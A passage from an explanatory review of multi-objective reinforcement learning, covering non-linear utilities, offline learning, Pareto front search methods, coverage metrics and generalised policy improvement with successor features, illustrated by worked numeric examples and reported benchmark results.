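over all valid occupancy measures, where f is the utility function and K is the number of objectives. As in the convexity proof for weighted sums, everything inside f is linear in x, and so are the conditions on x. If f is concave, this is therefore a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently, and the best x determines the policy.

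If utility is the smallest average, the problem becomes a linear programme, which is easier still. For the three routes, with shares x_A, x_B and x_C, the task is to find the largest z that satisfies

10x_A + 4x_C ≥ z and 10x_B + 4x_C ≥ z.

Adding the two conditions gives z ≤ 5 − x_C, because the shares add up to 1. The best solution never uses C, uses A and B equally often, and reaches z = 5.

A linear programme also solves the spaceship problem. The ship should teleport out on 80% of missions, go out indirectly on the other 20%, and always return indirectly. It then succeeds exactly 88% of the time, with a mean time of 11.2.

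Under SER, an agent that may randomise doesn't always need the accrued reward in its state, although Mertens and colleagues write that non-linear utility requires it under SER as well as ESR. In the problems that Agarwal and colleagues study, a randomised policy that depends only on the current state can reach any achievable long-run average. An agent that can't randomise may need the accrued reward to alternate between routes.

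If no small change to x improves a concave utility, then no large change does either. With other utilities, an agent can get stuck at a policy that is not the best. Suppose that utility is the larger of the two averages and that route B yields (0, 12). An agent that starts by taking A 60% of the time has averages of (6, 4.8). Taking A more often improves its utility, so it moves to (10, 0) and stops, although (0, 12) is better. For a convex utility like this one, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but there may be millions of them to search. The S-shaped scores for toxic doses can also leave an agent stuck at a worse policy.

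When the transition probabilities are unknown, Agarwal and colleagues' agent guesses them, solves the optimisation problem for that guess, follows the resulting policy for a while, and then updates the guess. The gap to the best utility shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is now the number of steps taken, so halving the gap takes about four times as many steps.

For problems too large for this method, they use a policy gradient based on the chain rule:

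∇f(J₁, …, J_K) = Σₖ (∂f/∂Jₖ)∇Jₖ,

where Jₖ is the policy's return on objective k. At each moment, the agent improves a weighted sum, but the weights change as it learns. If utility is log J₁ + log J₂ and the current returns are (8, 2), the weights are 1/8 and 1/2, so a small gain on the second objective counts four times as much as an equal gain on the first.

### Learning from fixed data

The learning methods above let the agent try actions and observe the results. In medicine or driving, that may be too dangerous, and the agent may have to learn from existing records. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, developed a method for this that covers both ESR and SER. It maximises

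G(E[F(R)]),

where F converts the returns R of one run into one or more utilities, and G combines the averages of those utilities. ESR is the case in which G simply adds them up, and SER the case in which F leaves the returns unchanged.

The method first removes the non-linearity of F. It adds the accrued reward and the time to the state, and replaces the reward at each step with the change in F:

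F(accrued reward + new reward) − F(accrued reward).

Over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving F of the total. If F returns the smaller of the two objectives' totals, receiving (10, 0) gives a reward of 0, and taking B afterwards gives a reward of 10. The agent can now add up rewards in the usual way, so under ESR an ordinary algorithm for learning from fixed data works with minor changes.

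If G is concave, the method then optimises over occupancy measures, as Agarwal and colleagues do, but with the enlarged state. F can have any shape here because it is already part of the rewards. The method estimates how much more or less often each situation would occur under the best policy than in the data. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those the best policy would take more often. A penalty keeps the policy close to the data.

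In one test, a taxi serves two groups of passengers. The ESR policy served both groups in every run, whereas the SER policy served only one group per run and balanced them across runs. In another test, a simulated walker that maximised forward progress relative to effort learned a crouched walk that saved energy but made it fall in 21.3% of runs. When Kim and colleagues added a second utility for staying upright, it fell in 1.7% of runs.

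AETDICE can also combine a non-linear F with a non-linear G, so it can optimize a policy for both single runs and averages. Mertens and colleagues had complained that no method did this. However, AETDICE doesn't solve their toxic-task example, because an S-shaped score of the average dose is not concave.

The main limitation is that the data must cover the accrued rewards as well as the states and actions. Suppose the data show agents taking B often after (0, 10) but never after (10, 0). An ordinary method would count B as covered by the data. AETDICE treats these as different situations, so it can't learn to take B after (10, 0), where B is worth 10. Each extra objective adds more combinations that the data must cover.

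## How can one agent prepare for many possible preferences?

All of these methods need the utility function before training starts. For preferences that are unknown or may change, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes using either a coverage set or a policy that takes the current preferences as an input.

With a coverage set, people can test each stored policy before using it, and some search methods bound how much the set is missing. A preference-conditioned policy is a single network, so what it learns for one trade-off can help with others. It can also respond to trade-offs absent from training, but only tests can show whether it responds well.

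### Searching the gaps in a front

The Pareto front contains an optimal policy for every user with a strictly increasing utility under SER. To store it, an agent has to find the policies in the dents, which weighted sums miss, and has to know when to stop looking. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, address both problems with Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO):

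1. Find the highest and lowest achievable value on each objective. These are two opposite corners of a box that contains the whole front.
2. Choose a reference point in a part of the box that is still open.
3. Search for a Pareto-optimal policy that beats the reference point on every objective.
4. If the search succeeds, store the policy. No policy can beat it on every objective, so rule out the region above it, and ignore the region that it dominates. If the search fails, rule out the region above the reference point.
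5. Repeat until the remaining gaps are smaller than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose the agent must choose one of the three routes without randomising. The box runs from (0, 0) to (10, 10), and the agent has already stored A and B from step 1. It takes (0, 0) as its first reference point, looks for a route with both numbers above 0, and finds C. Any other useful route must now lie in one of two rectangles, from (4, 0) to (10, 4) or from (0, 4) to (4, 10). The agent searches above (4, 0) and then above (0, 4), finds nothing, and stops.

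The upper corners of the gaps limit how much the agent could be missing. If U is the set of these corners and V the set of stored value vectors, every undiscovered Pareto-optimal vector is within

max over u in U of min over v in V of maxⱼ |uⱼ − vⱼ|

of a stored one on every objective j. Before the first search this bound is 10. Once the agent has found C, it is 4, because each remaining corner is 4 away from A or B. A user whose utility is the smaller of the two numbers can therefore lose at most 4 by choosing from the stored routes. The bound is less helpful to a user with a hard requirement, since even a small shortfall could make a policy unacceptable.

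One way to carry out step 3 is to maximise the sum of the objectives, on condition that each exceeds its reference value. In their experiments, Röpke and colleagues instead maximised

minⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ − rⱼ) + ρ Σⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ − rⱼ),

where v is the policy's value vector, r the reference point, λⱼ one divided by the range of objective j, and ρ a small number. This is a form of Chebyshev scalarisation. The first term is positive only if the policy beats the reference point on every objective, and the second breaks ties.

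The number of searches grows quickly with the number of objectives. If each objective's range is N times the tolerance, d objectives need at most N^d − (N − 1)^d searches. With N = 10, the limit is 19 searches for two objectives, 271 for three and 40,951 for five. Each search means training a policy, although Röpke and colleagues save some work by giving one network the reference point as an input.

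The bound also assumes that the search always finds a policy if one exists. Röpke and colleagues focus on deterministic policies with memory, which can alternate between objectives instead of randomising. Finding one that beats a given reference point is NP-hard, so they used modified versions of three standard learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN), which can miss a policy that exists. If the agent later finds a policy in a region it had ruled out, it corrects its records, but some mistakes may go undetected.

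They compared IPRO with three other methods on three tasks, with five training runs each. The table shows how far the worst-covered Pareto-optimal policy was from the nearest one that each method found, so lower is better:

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | Reacher (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
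| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The last two methods use weighted sums. They did badly on Deep Sea Treasure, where the front has dents, and best on Minecart, whose designers built it to have none. IPRO did well on all three tasks with PPO or A2C, but it usually needed more experience because it learns one policy at a time. The "true" front here is everything any method found, so an error of 0 doesn't prove that a method found every policy.

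*C-MORL* (2024) also uses constraints, but starts from policies that the agent already has. It improves each selected policy on one objective at a time, while keeping the others above limits based on their previous returns. Constraints can reach policies that weighted sums miss. For example, if the second customer must get at least 3 parcels, route C gives the first customer the most. Starting from trained policies saves work, but the agent doesn't track which regions it has ruled out, so it has no comparable bound on what it is missing.

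### Inventing users

A Pareto front of average returns doesn't cover users who care about the outcome of a single run. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes DPMORL, a method that generates a varied set of non-linear utility functions and trains one policy for each.

Each utility function is a small neural network whose weights can't be negative, so its output never falls when a return rises. To make the functions diverse, the method pushes each one apart from the most similar other function, in both values and slopes. It then adds 0.01 times the average of the returns to each function, which makes them all strictly increasing.

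To train each policy, DPMORL adds the accrued reward to the state and rewards the agent for each change in utility, as AETDICE does. It divides the reward at step t by γᵗ to cancel the discounting. DPMORL therefore optimises ESR and can use any standard learning algorithm.

Cai and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for a strictly increasing utility function is never stochastically dominated, meaning no policy with a different distribution of returns is at least as good for every non-decreasing utility function. Unlike the guarantee for ESR dominance, this also holds for users who need both objectives together. But it applies to each policy separately, so it doesn't ensure that the set contains a good policy for every user.

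The generated functions don't have to match the real user's preferences exactly. If one of them is √x + √y, route C scores 4 and routes A and B each score about 3.16, so the agent stores C. The user who wants the smaller number to be large can then choose C.

Each method trained 20 policies on each of five tasks, with ten million steps per policy. DPMORL had the highest expected utility on four tasks and the highest hypervolume on four. Cai and colleagues also drew 100 random requirements and recorded the probability that the best policy in each method's set met each requirement. On a simulated hopping robot, this probability averaged 0.76 for DPMORL and 0.47 for the next-best method.

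These results don't show how much of DPMORL's improvement came from non-linear utilities. The other methods all use weighted sums, yet their expected utilities on the hopping robot ranged from 175 to 2,374, compared with 3,493 for DPMORL. Such large differences between similar methods suggest that some of them trained badly.

### One network for every weighting

Neural networks that take preferences as an input are older than DPMORL. An influential version comes from Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*. Their network takes a state s and weights w, and estimates a vector of future returns Q(s, a, w) for each action a. To update an estimate, the agent combines the reward vector r it has just received with its estimate for the next state s′:

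new estimate = r + γQ(s′, a*, w*),

where a* and w* are the action and weights that maximise w·Q(s′, a, w′) over all actions a and all weights w′.

Earlier methods searched only over actions and kept w′ equal to w. Suppose the network has learned about the three routes but matched them to the wrong users. It predicts (0, 10) for a user with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (10, 0) for a user with weights (0.1, 0.9). For the first user, the older update uses only (0, 10), which is worth 1. The new update also searches the prediction for the second user, (10, 0), which is worth 9 to the first user. Yang and colleagues call this an envelope update because it uses the outer edge of everything the network has learned.

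If the agent can represent every value exactly, each full round of updates provably multiplies the largest error in utility by at most γ, so the estimates converge to the right utility for every weighting. The value vectors can still be ambiguous where two policies tie, as A and B do at equal weights. The proof depends on the identity w·(r + γQ) = w·r + γw·Q, so the method works only for weighted sums.

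The largest improvement was on a five-objective version of Super Mario Bros., where average utility rose from 163 to 321. On a tree with 64 rewards and six objectives, the agent's score rose from 0.914 to 0.987. This score combines how many of the optimal solutions the agent found with how many of its solutions were optimal. But Yang and colleagues built both the tree and their version of Deep Sea Treasure without dents, so every Pareto-optimal solution was optimal for some weighting. In Röpke and colleagues' later test on a front with dents, the same method had the largest error.

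The agent can reuse each recorded step for many different weightings of the objectives, because the environment behaves the same whatever the user wants. Some methods instead relabel the steps, replacing the weights the user asked for with the trade-off the agent achieved. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can fail when a hopping robot falls within a few dozen steps. The robot achieves only a narrow range of trade-offs, and relabelling substitutes these for all the preferences it was supposed to practise.

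Weighted sums are still a common choice for conditioned policies. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), for example, describes steering a humanoid robot by changing the weights at test time.

### Learning before seeing the reward

Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, start from a method that prepares for any reward function at all. It trains two networks, F and B, whose product F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) estimates how often the agent will later reach s′ and take action a′. The vector z encodes the reward that the agent is currently pursuing. Once a reward function R is available, the agent computes

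z = average of B(s, a)R(s, a) over its recorded experience,

and the value of an action is F(s, a, z)·z. This works because total future reward is the sum, over all situations, of how often the agent visits them times what they yield.

For a user with weights w, the reward is w·r(s, a). Chen and colleagues found that the original method, applied unchanged, did poorly because it trained on random vectors z that were mostly unrelated to such rewards. Their version, MORL-FB, computes z from random weights and a small batch of experience. Different batches give slightly different vectors for the same weights, so the agent also trains on a range of related rewards.

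On six simulated robot tasks with up to five objectives, MORL-FB had the best or nearly the best expected utility and hypervolume. In a harder test, Chen and colleagues trained the agent only on equal weights and on weights that put everything on one objective. Its performance hardly changed, while that of two leading rival methods dropped noticeably.

Chen and colleagues use only weighted sums, but the underlying method accepts any reward that depends on the current state and action. In principle, it could handle a non-linear utility under RSR, with R set to the utility of each step's reward vector. It couldn't handle ESR unless the state included the accrued reward, and no reward function of state and action can express SER in general.

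### Learning trade-offs from recorded behaviour

*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a conditioned policy, FP2, entirely on existing data. Like the generative models that produce images, FP2 gradually turns random noise into its output, a short sequence of states and actions. Its inputs are a vector of weights, a text description such as "run economically", and target returns.

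FP2 trains in three stages. It first learns from a large collection of runs, both good and bad. It then trains on the best runs, which are those that no other run in the data dominates and those dominated only by runs in that first group. Finally, it can adapt to new preferences or a new task with a little extra data.

Yang and colleagues removed 30% of the data to test whether FP2 can handle unfamiliar preferences. Across 36 comparisons with MODULI, the strongest earlier method, FP2 improved hypervolume by a median of only 0.98%, but it improved how evenly the solutions were spread by a median of 29%. They also trained FP2 on five robot tasks and then gave it 1,000 training steps on a sixth, where it did better than a model that started from scratch. They acknowledge that this may reflect general experience with robot movement as well as knowledge of trade-offs.

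FP2 imitates recorded runs labeled with weights and doesn't calculate a utility. Fixed templates turn the same weights into text descriptions, so the text input doesn't let a user express a non-linear preference. Removing the text input made little difference on five of the six tasks.

### Weights that pick one policy

Even for users who care only about averages, a weighted sum is a poor way to control the result, because a tiny change in the weights can switch it from route B to route A. An objective with much larger rewards can also dominate even when its weight is small, as Li and colleagues point out.

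Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, show that Chebyshev scalarisation (which they spell "Tchebycheff") gives better control. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall from a utopian point, here (10, 10). If the agent randomises between A and B, its averages are (x, 10 − x). With weights λ and 1 − λ, the best x makes the two weighted shortfalls equal:

λ(10 − x) = (1 − λ)x, so x = 10λ.

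A user who sets λ to 0.6 gets (6, 4), and one who sets it to 0.7 gets (7, 3). A weighted sum gives both users (10, 0).

Qiu and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy minimises the largest weighted shortfall for some positive weights, whether or not the agent is allowed to randomise. If only one policy achieves the minimum, it is Pareto-optimal. They also consider the Pareto suboptimality gap, which is roughly the amount that must be added to each of a policy's values before no policy on the front beats it on every objective. Minimising this gap also leads to a policy on the front, but the user can't influence which one.

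Ties can still cause trouble. At equal weights, for example, route C ties with the earlier route D, which yields (4, 9) and dominates it. A smooth version of the rule avoids this by taking every shortfall into account:

u(v) = −τ log Σₖ exp(ωₖ(Iₖ − vₖ)/τ),

where v is the value vector, I the utopian point, ω the weights and τ the amount of smoothing. As τ approaches 0, the largest shortfall decides everything. With τ = 1 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the best mixture of A and B yields about (6.4, 3.6). This is still on the front, whereas CAPQL's entropy bonus can move the result off it.

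Qiu and colleagues' algorithm for the original rule repeatedly raises the weight of whichever objective is furthest behind and improves the policy for the resulting weighted sum. It returns a random mixture of all the policies it has tried, so it is unsuitable for users who care about the result of each run. A second version explores the environment before anyone has given a preference, and can then compute a policy for any number of users without further exploration. Halving the error takes about four times as much exploration. Both versions assume a finite number of states and actions.

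Kubo and colleagues combine the smooth rule with a preference-conditioned policy. They prove three facts for MOMDPs with finitely many states and actions:

- Each set of positive weights has exactly one optimal value vector, and that vector is Pareto-optimal.
- Every Pareto-optimal vector is optimal for some positive weights.
- A small change in the weights causes only a small change in the vector, as long as no weight is too close to zero.

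Trying many closely spaced weights therefore covers the front without large jumps. Their algorithm finds the policy for given weights using the same chain rule as Agarwal and colleagues' policy gradient, and it penalises large changes from the previous policy. The remaining gap in utility shrinks at least as fast as 1/k, where k is the number of updates.

The proofs don't cover neural networks, which Kubo and colleagues instead tested on eight standard tasks. Among six methods, theirs had the best average rank for hypervolume, 1.75, while C-MORL and CAPQL tied for fourth with 4.12. Its average rank for expected utility was also the best, at 3.12 compared with 3.38 for the next-best method, but that difference is smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.5 on each rank.

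This approach handles non-linear utility, but only under SER. It covers the whole front, so it includes the best average for any user with a strictly increasing utility. The user still has to find the right setting. For a user who wants the smaller average to be as large as possible, equal weights are right only if the utopian point has the same value for both objectives. If the agent overestimates it as (12, 10), equal weights lead to (6, 4) instead of (5, 5).

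### Measuring coverage

Researchers mainly use three measures to judge how well a set of policies covers possible preferences:

- Hypervolume is the size of the region between a reference point and the set's value vectors.
- Expected utility is the average, over a distribution of users, of the utility of each user's favourite policy in the set.
- Maximum utility loss is the most that any user loses by choosing from the set instead of from the whole front.

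Hypervolume doesn't require any assumption about users, which is probably why it is so common. But it can disagree with what users want. Suppose one agent has stored routes A and B, another has stored only C, and each user must pick one route and use it every day:

| Measure | A and B | Only C |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Hypervolume from (−2, −2) | 44 | 36 |
| Expected utility if users have weighted sums, with all weights equally likely | 7.5 | 4 |
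| Utility for a user who wants the smaller number to be large | 0 | 4 |
| Maximum utility loss for all of these users | 4 | 6 |

Röpke and colleagues warn that the choice of reference point strongly affects hypervolume. With a reference point of (−2, −2), hypervolume is higher for A and B than for C, although A and B are worthless to the user who wants balance. C scores higher if the reference point is (0, 0), although most users whose preferences are weighted sums would be better off with A and B.

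This also happens in practice. On one of Cai and colleagues' tasks, a method called GPI-PD had the highest expected utility, 6.98, and the lowest hypervolume, 0.14. DPMORL's expected utility was almost the same, at 6.89, but its hypervolume was 16.39.

The other two measures depend on which users the researchers assume. In the example, A and B have the higher expected utility if fewer than about 47% of users want balance and the rest have weighted-sum utilities. Maximum utility loss depends less on how common each kind of user is, but it requires utilities on a comparable scale. Röpke and colleagues generate random increasing functions and scale them to run from 0 to 1. They note that these functions tend to be risk-averse, so the measure underrepresents users who prefer risk.

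Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether a conditioned policy responds correctly to the preference input. If a network gives route B to everyone who should get A, and A to everyone who should get B, its hypervolume is unchanged. But the utility each user receives, which is what Chen and colleagues measure, falls from an average of 7.5 to 2.5.

Finally, researchers usually calculate hypervolume from average returns, so it can't detect failures under ESR. With (0, 0) as the reference point, tossing a coin each day to choose between A and B has a hypervolume of 25, compared with 16 for C. But the coin toss is worth nothing to someone who needs both customers to receive parcels every day.

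## What does generalised policy improvement guarantee?

Generalised policy improvement (GPI) is a rule that lets an agent switch between its stored policies from state to state, instead of following one throughout. If utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, the combined policy is provably at least as good as the best stored one.

### One vector for every weighting

Before it can switch, the agent has to know what each stored policy is worth to the current user. Working this out afresh for every new user would take about as long as training. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by storing vectors instead of numbers. Suppose that each step yields a vector of features φ, and that a user with weights w receives the reward w·φ. The successor features of policy i are

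ψᵢ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …],

the expected discounted sum of features if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy i from then on. With a weighted sum, the agent can apply the weights after adding and averaging, so the value of this behaviour to the user is simply

Qᵢ(s, a) = w·ψᵢ(s, a).

The vector ψᵢ depends on the environment and the policy, but not on w. If the features are quantities of goods and the weights are their prices, the agent can evaluate the policy at new prices just by multiplying ψᵢ by the new w. The agent can learn ψᵢ with standard methods because successor features satisfy a Bellman equation in which φ replaces the reward.

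*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) shows that if the features are the rewards on each objective, successor features are exactly the vector of expected returns that a multi-objective agent already learns. Researchers working on successor features and those working on multi-objective learning had mostly studied the same problem separately.

The method has limits even before it combines any policies. Chen and colleagues note that someone must choose the features in advance and may leave out something that matters. The stored vectors also become wrong if the environment changes. In a team, each agent's environment includes its teammates. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) therefore describes successor features that also take the teammates' context as input, so they stay valid when the teammates' objectives change.

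### Combining policies state by state

In each state, GPI looks at every action and every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

Consider a problem with two steps and no discounting. Step one offers (10, 0) or (0, 2), and step two offers (2, 0) or (0, 10). Policy 1, trained only for the first objective, collects (12, 0). Policy 2, trained only for the second, collects (0, 12). A user who gives each objective a weight of one half values both at 6. The successor features at step one are:

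| Choice in step one | If policy 1 takes over | If policy 2 takes over |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (12, 0), worth 6 | (10, 10), worth 10 |
| (0, 2) | (2, 2), worth 2 | (0, 12), worth 6 |

The highest value is 10, so the agent takes (10, 0). In step two it compares (2, 0), worth 1, with (0, 10), worth 5, and takes (0, 10). It ends with (10, 10), worth 10. This is the best possible result for this user, and neither stored policy would have produced it. For a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same four vectors are worth 10.8, 10, 2 and 1.2, so the agent behaves like policy 1.

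Barreto and colleagues' theorem states that GPI's value is at least maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) for every state and action. Write Q_max(s, a) for that maximum, and suppose that the agent knows all the values exactly. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Qᵢ(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the average of Qᵢ(s′, b), where s′ is the next state and b is the action policy i takes there.
2. Qᵢ(s′, b) is at most Q_max(s′, b), which is at most Q_max(s′, π(s′)), because GPI picks the action with the highest Q_max.
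3. So the immediate reward plus γ times the average of Q_max(s′, π(s′)) is at least Qᵢ(s, a). This holds for every stored policy, so it is also at least Q_max(s, a). In other words, letting GPI choose one more action before a stored policy takes over never lowers the value.
4. The same argument applies at s′, at the state after that, and so on. After k repetitions, whatever is left to the stored policies counts only γ^k times, which shrinks to nothing. What remains is the value of following GPI throughout.

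The theorem assumes that γ is below 1. The same argument works without discounting in problems with a fixed last step, such as the example, because the run ends after finitely many repetitions.

GPI's policy is at least as good as every stored policy, but it may not be optimal. Suppose an agent can take (6, 6) and stop, or go to a depot and choose between (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7). The stored policies, each trained for one objective, go to the depot and take (10, 0) or (0, 10). At equal weights, GPI therefore values the depot at 5, so it takes (6, 6) and gets 6. It misses (7, 7) because it values each action as if a stored policy took over afterwards. If it started in the depot, it would choose (7, 7).

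### How far away is the nearest trained preference?

Barreto and colleagues also bound how much an unfamiliar user can lose. Suppose that stored policy j is optimal for weights wⱼ, that φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and that the agent's value estimates are wrong by at most ε. For a user with weights w, the value of GPI is below the optimal value by at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

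The first part covers the difference in preferences. At each step, the new user's reward differs from the old user's by at most δ = φ_max‖w − wⱼ‖. Over a whole run, the new user's best policy can therefore be worth up to δ/(1 − γ) more to them than the stored policy, which is the old user's best, was worth to the old user. The stored policy can also be worth up to δ/(1 − γ) less to the new user than it was to the old one. Together, these differences mean that the stored policy falls short of the new user's best by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). By the theorem, GPI does at least as well as the stored policy, apart from estimation errors.

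A user whose preferences are close to trained ones will therefore lose little, but the preferences may need to be very close. If γ is 0.99 and φ_max is 1, the bound multiplies the distance between the user's weights and the nearest trained weights by 200. A user with weights (0.5, 0.5) could lose about 28 if the nearest trained weights are (0.6, 0.4), while no policy can be worth more than 71 to that user. If the nearest trained weights are (1, 0), the bound is 141, which guarantees nothing because no two policies can differ by more than that. With two objectives, an agent with perfect estimates would need about 142 policies, trained at evenly spaced weights, to guarantee every user a loss of at most 1.

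The true loss is often much smaller than the bound. In the depot problem, (7, 7) is optimal for every weight on the first objective between 0.3 and 0.7, so one policy is optimal for all those users. The bound doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the distance between preferences, not on whether the best behaviour changes.

Estimation errors can reduce the expected return as much as unfamiliar preferences can. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in the estimates can reduce it by up to 20, and the combined policy may then be worse than the best stored one. GPI also favours overestimated actions, because it chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Barreto and colleagues' agent therefore keeps updating the successor features of whichever stored policy determined its last action.

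*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extends the bound to rewards that are not weighted sums of the features. It adds a term for how badly the closest weighted sum fits the reward, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the fit gets worse. The guarantee still concerns a reward the agent receives at each step, not a non-linear utility of the whole run or of the average.

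The first experiments suggest that combining policies helps considerably. In one, an agent moves through four rooms to a goal, collecting three kinds of objects with positive or negative values. These values change every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in a row. Over 30 runs, the agent with successor features and GPI earned more than twice as much reward as one that reused old policies in a simpler way, and that agent earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. The agents were told when the values changed, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would detect a change themselves. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions, and its performance on the other 8 improved as well.

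### Which weights should the agent train next?

The depot agent would have served its user perfectly if it had stored one more policy. Alegre and colleagues (2022) prove that GPI is optimal for every weighted sum once the stored policies form a convex coverage set, because one of those policies is then optimal for the user and GPI is at least as good as that policy. GPI is useful while the set is still incomplete. With a complete set and exact values, the agent could do equally well by following the best stored policy.

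To complete the set, the agent has to decide which weights to train on. With two objectives, the problem can be drawn on a graph, with the weight on the first objective, w, on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis. A policy with the value vector (v₁, v₂) is then a straight line from height v₂ at w = 0 to height v₁ at w = 1. The best stored policy for each user is the one whose line is highest at that user's weight. Roijers and colleagues note that the highest pieces of these lines always form a convex chain, shaped like a sagging rope. Its kinks are the corner weights, where the best stored policy changes. The two ends of the graph also count as corners.

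In the depot problem, the line for (10, 0) rises from 0 to 10 and the line for (0, 10) falls from 10 to 0. They cross at w = 0.5, at a height of 5. The two stored policies do worst for a user with these weights.

The largest loss is always at a corner weight, so the agent can ignore the infinitely many weights in between. Between two neighbouring corners, the best stored utility is a straight line, and the best achievable utility is a convex curve on or above it. The gap between them is therefore convex, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. With more objectives, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) proves that the weights for which a given outcome is best form a convex region, and that solving the problem only at the extreme points of these regions misses nothing.

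Optimistic linear support, an earlier algorithm that Alegre and colleagues adapted to successor features, uses this fact as follows:

1. Train one policy for each objective alone.
2. Find the corner weights of the stored policies.
3. For each corner, calculate the highest utility that could still be possible there, given the best utilities found at the weights already trained.
4. Train at the corner where this figure exceeds the best stored utility by the most.
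5. If the result is new, store it and calculate the corners again. Stop when no untrained corner is left.

In the depot problem, the first two policies show that neither objective can exceed 10. As (10, 10) might be achievable, the possible gain at w = 0.5 is 10 − 5 = 5. Training there finds (7, 7), a real gain of 2. The new line is flat at 7 and creates two new corners, at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7. A gain of up to 1.2 still seems possible at each corner, but training finds nothing new. After five rounds of training, the agent has three policies and a proof that they are enough for every weighted sum.

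In general, the number of rounds is at most roughly the number of policies in the set plus the number of its corners. If each round of training produces a policy within ε of optimal, the final set is also within ε of optimal for every user.

Alegre and colleagues' version, SFOLS, applies GPI to the unfinished set. On a form of the submarine task Deep Sea Treasure, GPI could reproduce the whole convex coverage set after SFOLS had trained only three policies. On a robot arm with four targets, GPI did much better than the best single stored policy until the fifth round, when the set had become good enough that the difference disappeared. A rival method, which always trains for the user whom the current set serves worst in absolute terms, did better than SFOLS in the first five rounds of the four-room task but then stopped improving. A user's utility can be low because no policy can raise it,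 and more training for that user is then wasted.

### Betting on guaranteed gains

In practice, SFOLS's estimate of the possible gain can be far too high, as with the 5 at the depot. The estimate also assumes that the agent has found the best policy at every weight it has trained on, so an undertrained policy distorts all later choices.

Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, replace the optimistic estimate with a gain that the agent can already achieve. Their algorithm, GPI-LS, trains at the corner weight where

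utility of the GPI policy − utility of the best stored policy

is largest. At the depot this is 6 − 5 = 1, and in the two-step example it is 10 − 6 = 4. GPI-LS removes a corner from its list only when training there has finished, so it can store a half-trained policy and return to it later.

The gain that GPI guarantees can be zero even when a better policy exists. Suppose that the agent can take (10, 0) or (0, 10) at once, or go to a depot that offers (9, 0), (0, 9) and (7, 7). The two specialists never go to the depot, and if they did, they would take (9, 0) or (0, 9). At equal weights, GPI therefore values the depot at 4.5, less than the 5 available at once, and its gain is zero, although taking (7, 7) would improve utility by 2. GPI-LS can therefore use the gain only to decide the order of training, and still has to train at every corner weight before it can stop with a guarantee.

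A second algorithm, GPI-PD, also selects which experiences to learn from. It trains a model of the environment to simulate extra experience, and concentrates on situations where switching to another stored policy would raise the value most. If GPI can't improve a policy in any state, for any action, that policy is already optimal.

Alegre and colleagues tested both algorithms on three tasks:

| Task | Objectives | Compared with | Result |
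|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, ten optimal value vectors | Treasure, time | SFOLS and envelope Q-learning, all with 4,000 steps per round | GPI-LS quickly reached almost zero maximum utility loss, while SFOLS settled on a worse set |
| Minecart | Two ores, fuel | The same two methods, with the same networks | GPI-LS and GPI-PD reached almost zero maximum utility loss |
| Hopping robot | Speed, height | PGMORL, which trains six agents in parallel | Both had higher expected utility, although PGMORL had ten times as many interactions |

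The first two comparisons are the better evidence for choosing weights by guaranteed gains. In Deep Sea Treasure, 4,000 steps were often too few to find the best policy, and SFOLS then chose the wrong weights to train next. On the hopping robot, the new algorithms also used a learning method that reuses old data many times, while PGMORL's method needs fresh data. This difference probably accounts for some of the tenfold saving.

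These tests used only weighted sums as utilities, so they don't show the difficulty GPI-LS had with a Pareto front that had concave regions in Röpke and colleagues' comparison.

The GPI rule also had to change for the robot, which can turn its joints by any amount. The agent can't compare every possible action, so it compares only those that its network outputs for the stored weights. With exact values, the theorem would still hold, because the proof requires only that each stored policy's own action is among the candidates. But the agent can no longer find an action that none of its policies would take, such as choosing (7, 7) when it is already in the depot.

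*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* uses GPI-LS's method of choosing weights for its truck controller, but trains the policies with proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts them directly.

### What more objectives cost

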